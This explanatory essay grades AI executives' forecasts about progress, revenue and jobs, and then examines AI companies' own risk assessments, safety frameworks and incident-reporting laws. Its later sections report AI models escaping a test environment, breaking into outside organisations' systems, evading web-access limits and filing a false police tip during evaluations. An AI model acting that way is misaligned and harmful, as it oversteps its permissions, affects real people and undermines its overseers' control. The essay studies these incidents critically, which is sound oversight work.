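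By March 2026, the forecast looked better to some observers. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. The post offered no count. Its estimate is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's figure of just over 75% for its production code that autumn, unless most of the world's new lines are in throwaway scripts and hobby projects rather than production code. The studies of GitHub developers also showed that far more code has not meant far more finished software.

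Amodei has since made a forecast that is harder to meet. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him saying in January 2026 that AI might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end", which would mean by January 2027 at the latest. In October 2026, most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed people's help, so AI seems unlikely to be doing all of that work there by then.

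### Agents at work and machines smarter than people

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers used agents in their daily work that year, so the first part came true in a weak sense. The second part did not come true for most companies, since nearly all the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity. But Altman wrote "may" and "first", so he could claim success if agents had changed only a handful of firms.

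Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains its own models, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the best AI result was 35 points out of 42, which earned a gold medal, but several teenagers scored higher. Musk was also "100%" sure that AI would exceed all human intelligence combined by 2030. If that forecast is wrong, its Brier score will be 1, the worst possible.

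AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei as missed, and only one of its five settled forecasts as correct. Todd's more favorable assessment of company leaders is compatible with that count, because the site collects the most prominent predictions and marks a forecast that came true late the same as one that never did.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades public forecasts, marks as false a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, so the prediction was about 11 months early.

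In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic the only AI company known to have an official date of this kind. AI has arguably reached that standard in mathematics. But the forecast doesn't specify a test for biology, engineering or the other subjects, so Redwood had to devise its own measure to judge it. Anthropic and its critics could therefore look at the same models in spring 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

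### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because the five years end in May 2030. It will be hard to score even then, because "could" has no probability attached and statistical agencies do not count entry-level white-collar jobs separately. Amodei also meant it as a warning, and governments or companies might act on it and change the outcome.

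His incentives are less obvious than Musk's. Warning that AI will replace millions of workers may attract investors and customers by making the product seem powerful, but it also makes regulation more likely. Other people in the industry have a similar incentive to make dramatic predictions. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted that most of India's outsourced programmers would lose their jobs within a year or two, but they did not.

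The best evidence for Amodei's warning is a gap in hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. That is what we would expect if AI were taking over the work of beginners, and both the New York firms and the British ones in earlier surveys said that AI was leading them to hire less.

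The report names AI only as a possible cause of the fall in white-collar employment, and the timing suggests that AI wasn't the main one. The fall began in April 2023, but as late as February 2024 only 5.4% of American firms used AI in production. Companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates had risen steeply. Esposito and Zhang found no difference in job flows between industries more and less exposed to AI.

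The size of the gap also depends on the trend line. If there were 70 million white-collar jobs in early 2020, a trend 0.3 percentage points a year slower would shrink the estimated gap by about 1.4 million jobs.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would be far smaller than Amodei described. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so 1.5 million more people out of work would raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point. Todd forecast in 2025 that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment, and he says it has not. Amodei's forecast for 2030 may still be right, since the change could come late and quickly. But employers' layoff forecasts have been much higher than the layoffs the same firms later reported, which is a reason to expect that his forecast is also too high.

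### Why some subjects are easier to forecast

Leaders of AI companies have an advantage in forecasting what AI can do, because they decide how much computing power to use and see new models before anyone else. Progress has also been fairly regular when measured correctly. Todd says he used to think that a score that rose from 2% to 4% in one period might rise from 10% to 12% in another, when the equivalent step was to double again, to 20%. He also forecast a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

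Revenue depends on customers and rivals as well. Forlini attributes part of OpenAI's shortfall to a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2, while Anthropic was winning business customers. When one company loses sales to the other, their combined revenue stays the same, so the industry's revenue may be easier to forecast than any one company's. But the total can still surprise forecasters, as it did when it grew 4.8-fold in 2025.

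Social effects are the hardest to forecast because they depend on many steps happening in turn. Suppose AI replaces a job by a certain date only if the model can do the work, the employer buys it, managers reorganize the office, and they then cut the job. If each step has a 70% chance of happening on time, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is 24%. A leader who is right about what the model can do can still be badly wrong about jobs. Forecasters also have fewer figures to extrapolate, which Epoch AI suggests is one reason its volunteers did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks.

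### The leaders whose companies succeeded

People quote Altman and Amodei because OpenAI and Anthropic became very large, so judging leaders' foresight by their forecasts risks survivorship bias. Both companies raised and spent billions of dollars on the assumption that larger models would keep improving and that customers would pay for them. If that had been wrong, both might have failed, and few people would now be checking their chief executives' forecasts. Some of the leaders' apparent skill may therefore be luck.

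The effect can be strong. If 20 company heads each guess at random which of five years a new technology will take off, on average four will guess correctly, invest at the right time and become famous. Those four will have a perfect record on the most important question of their careers, but only a one-in-five chance of guessing the next date correctly.

The leaders have probably done better than guessing, since they saw unreleased models and much of the progress followed a trend. But Todd, Luu and the AI Forecast Ledger all began with forecasts that had already attracted attention. A better test would list every company that was training large models in, say, 2022, including those that have since closed or been sold, and grade what each of their leaders predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach with its own forecasters, choosing the people and questions in advance and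 reporting wrong forecasts as well as right ones.

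## AI companies' assessments of the risks of their own models

AI companies also publish assessments of how much harm their models could do. These are harder to check than company leaders' forecasts of progress, revenue and jobs, because most of the harms they cover, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help, have not happened. A few of the assessments can be compared with later evidence. The companies' warnings about what new models can do have been at least partly right, but nobody can yet test their conclusion that the remaining risk is low.

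### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous AI abilities. It sets a threshold for each ability and lists the protections the company will add when a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that can improve itself. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that the original version defined rising levels of protection. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the next level in place in time.

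System cards report how each new model did in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests for dangerous abilities, misuse and "reward hacking", in which a model cheats to get a good score. It also assessed, for the first time, whether the models might act against their makers' intentions.

A risk report gives a company's overall judgment of how dangerous its models are with their protections in place. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published its first full report, on several kinds of catastrophic risk, in February 2026 and plans to publish one every three to six months.

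Company staff write all of these documents, and company leaders decide how to act on them. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders advises management on risky launches, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

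Promises about a company's own conduct are the easiest statements to check, but the company can withdraw them. Anthropic never announced a pause under its original policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept that promise. Publishing a framework is somewhat like registering a drug trial, since the company states in advance what would count as dangerous. But a company can rewrite its framework after seeing what its models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026, which at least lets readers see the changes.

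If outsiders can test a model, they can check the company's claims about what it can do, but they usually can't check a conclusion such as "the risk is very low", because it gives no number and refers to an event that may never occur.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some AI researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, including the full one in November.

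By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases. That makes the warning look exaggerated, but the evidence is weak because it came from OpenAI and covered nine months when the full version was not public. Misuse would also have been hard to spot. OpenAI's own detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too inaccurate to rely on alone.

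OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, adapted it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But the full model's text was not much more convincing than that of the smaller versions already available. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, which OpenAI had released in August. Other organizations had also released larger models since then, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer prevent much misuse.

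### Precautions against biological weapons

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protection, which made the model harder to steal and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a provisional precaution and said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires this level.

On June 18, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. Its o3 model was still below that level. Executives gave reporters the same forecast, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out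 tasks for a user, and treated it as "High".

The forecast therefore came true in 29 days, but OpenAI made the forecast, tested the model and assigned the rating. It had probably begun testing the agent when it made the forecast, since the launch was only a month away. OpenAI also assigned the rating without definitive evidence that the agent was that dangerous. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, praises that decision as precautionary. The result shows that OpenAI predicted its own rating, but it doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with ChatGPT agent.

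A precaution can also be sensible even if it proves unnecessary. Suppose extra protections cost a company $50 million, and omitting them from a model that needs them would cause $5 billion of harm. The protections are worth adding whenever the chance that the model needs them is above 1%. If the company adds them whenever it estimates a 5% chance, and its estimates are accurate, they will be unnecessary about 19 times out of 20. Scoring each of those cases as a false alarm would count good decisions as errors.

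Outsiders could test the rating with a randomized trial like the ones that measure programmers' speed. Researchers would ask novices to do a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, and let half of them use the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investing in studies of this kind. The results would not directly show whether the model helps people make a real weapon, and OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make one.

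### The hacking warning about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a large advance in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave a limited group of organizations access so that they could secure their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*) quoted a sceptic who accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" by praising a model that outsiders could not evaluate.

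The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview completed the whole of one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it at all.

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separately examined the two halves of Anthropic's claim: finding flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a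 range of one to five. Some critics had found the two models about equal, but they relied on results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests that both models had nearly mastered.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws was harder to confirm. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public lists was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and organizations that spend much more on looking for flaws will find more with any competent model. The increase would measure Mythos Preview's ability only if spending had stayed the same.

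The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was probably judging which were real and serious.

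Epoch AI's review supports about half of Anthropic's claim, so the warning was more than advertising. The review isn't fully independent, since some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the government's tests support the same conclusion. Neither the review nor the tests can show whether restricting the model prevented any attacks. The restriction did not last long. Nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

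### Incidents during testing

AI companies' models have also broken into outside systems during safety tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had used an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

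The first search missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records to share with METR, the research organization that ran the trial of programmers. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other cases as serious. Anthropic thus used its own model to look for its models' misconduct, though automatic review may be the only practical way to check so many records.

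| Incident | Who found it | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of a British government test | AISI | August 4 |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, in January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | September 9 |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5, on July 18 | Anthropic | October 9 |

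Another organization's disclosure or request led to the discovery in two of the four rows, and AISI made the discovery in a third. How much a company learns about its own models therefore seems to depend a good deal on outside pressure.

The measured rate of such behavior depends heavily on how often a model has the chance to misbehave. Four break-ins in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, but in most of those records the model had no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate from a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be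 anywhere from 11% to 35%. This rate also covers a wider range of actions than break-ins, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off during the test. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often models do this in ordinary use.

### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed milder behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it had told the White House and every agency involved.

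Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They said the delay in detecting and reporting it was two months and called it unacceptable.

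The site's spam filter, rather than anything Anthropic did, kept the tip from doing much harm, so the delay is a more useful measure of Anthropic's controls than the harm. Feynman made a similar objection when NASA treated successful flights as proof that the Shuttle's seals were safe. A company that needs 81 days to find and report a false tip might also need weeks to notice something worse, although it may monitor riskier activity more closely.

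Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are reasonable, but outsiders can't check most of the cases without the names. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police issued their own statement. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic also says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

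### Reasons to play risk down, and to play it up

A company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a launch, pay for protections or refuse some customers, and the finding gives regulators and plaintiffs something to cite. These incentives, which Boeing also had when it rated the severity of an MCAS failure, push towards low estimates of risk.

Companies also have incentives to overstate their models' risks. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Warnings can also encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals. If testing a model to a legal standard costs $10 million, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $100 million.

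A company's incentives to exaggerate its model's abilities and to play down the remaining risk need not cancel out, because they affect different statements. The company benefits most if people believe that its model is extremely capable and that its safeguards make the remaining risk small. Companies claim roughly this in their documents. The claim may be true, but given these incentives, a company's frank warning about a model's abilities is not good evidence that its assessment of the remaining risk is equally frank.

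The companies reply that waiting for proof would be worse. OpenAI said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In its framework, OpenAI also commits not to release a "High" model until it is confident that it has reduced the risk sufficiently, which can cost it sales. Restricting Mythos Preview also had a cost, at least for nine weeks. Such decisions are better evidence of sincerity than warnings alone, though they don't show that the risk estimates are right.

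On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

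Anthropic argues that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it does, so the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders. It defended the new policy on similar grounds, arguing that if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on, the careful one would lose influence and the danger would remain. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the earlier version's shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

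That argument could justify the change, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise that a company drops because its competitors haven't matched it gives little protection in a race, when the public most needs it. The number of signatures shows how many people distrust Anthropic, not how large the risk is. The critics' strongest point is that Anthropic removed a commitment outsiders could have checked. The reports and outside reviews it added instead are useful but do not oblige it to stop.

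### Why waiting does not test a low estimate

Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a critic puts it at 1 in 20. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 99.8% if the company is right and 90% if the critic is right. After two such years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should think there is about a 52.5% chance that the company is. It would take about 60 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favor the company by 20 to 1.

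AI models will not stay the same for even a year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. One model's safe record is only weak evidence that its successor will be safe, because the successor may have new abilities. NASA's managers had 24 flights of much the same Shuttle to judge from, and even those were too few to show whether the chance of losing the Shuttle on a flight was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

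AI companies usually don't put a number on the risks they rate. "Very low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to allow a model's release. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The change shows that the company is willing to revise a rating upwards, but outsiders can't tell whether its estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

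Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a rating. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with access to some unpublished material, and two of its 2026 reviews reached different verdicts. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The claim may still be correct, but Anthropic's case on a similar question for an earlier model rested partly on staff surveys, which are weak evidence.

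In March 2026, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the first verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into an outside system in January. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate. But the late discovery shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly for them.

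The categories in a risk report can also leave out the risk that materializes first. Anthropic's August report gave no formal rating for hacking, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and all four break-ins came from hacking tests. The Reactor Safety Study similarly did not cover some causes of later meltdowns.

### What the law requires

Until 2025, companies published these documents voluntarily. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers in August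 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Companies with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the maker shows they pose no systemic risk |
| Risk documents | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Assessment of serious risks, documented for the AI Office |
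| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives the reports | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the state's financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

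The strictest duties in the state laws apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which weakens the argument that companies warn of danger in order to burden small rivals. A very capable model may fall below the thresholds for training effort if its developer finds a more efficient way to train it.

The incident rules are narrow. California counts an incident as critical mainly if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during an evaluation built to provoke it. Read literally, the rules probably would not have required Anthropic to report the false police tip or most of the break-ins during tests. The public learned about them because Anthropic and AISI chose to publish. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, collects mistakes and near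 misses that hurt nobody.

Reports under California's law are also confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027, which will show roughly how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

Neither state requires an independent audit of a company's risk assessment. California forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue those that do. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would protect many honest estimates that turn out to be far too low. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be best placed to know that a document is misleading.

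The European Union's AI Office can demand a company's documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also asks companies to bring in outside evaluators for many of their riskiest models. The AI Office can therefore do some of the checks on an AI model that the FDA's statisticians do on a drug, but companies do not need its approval to release a model.
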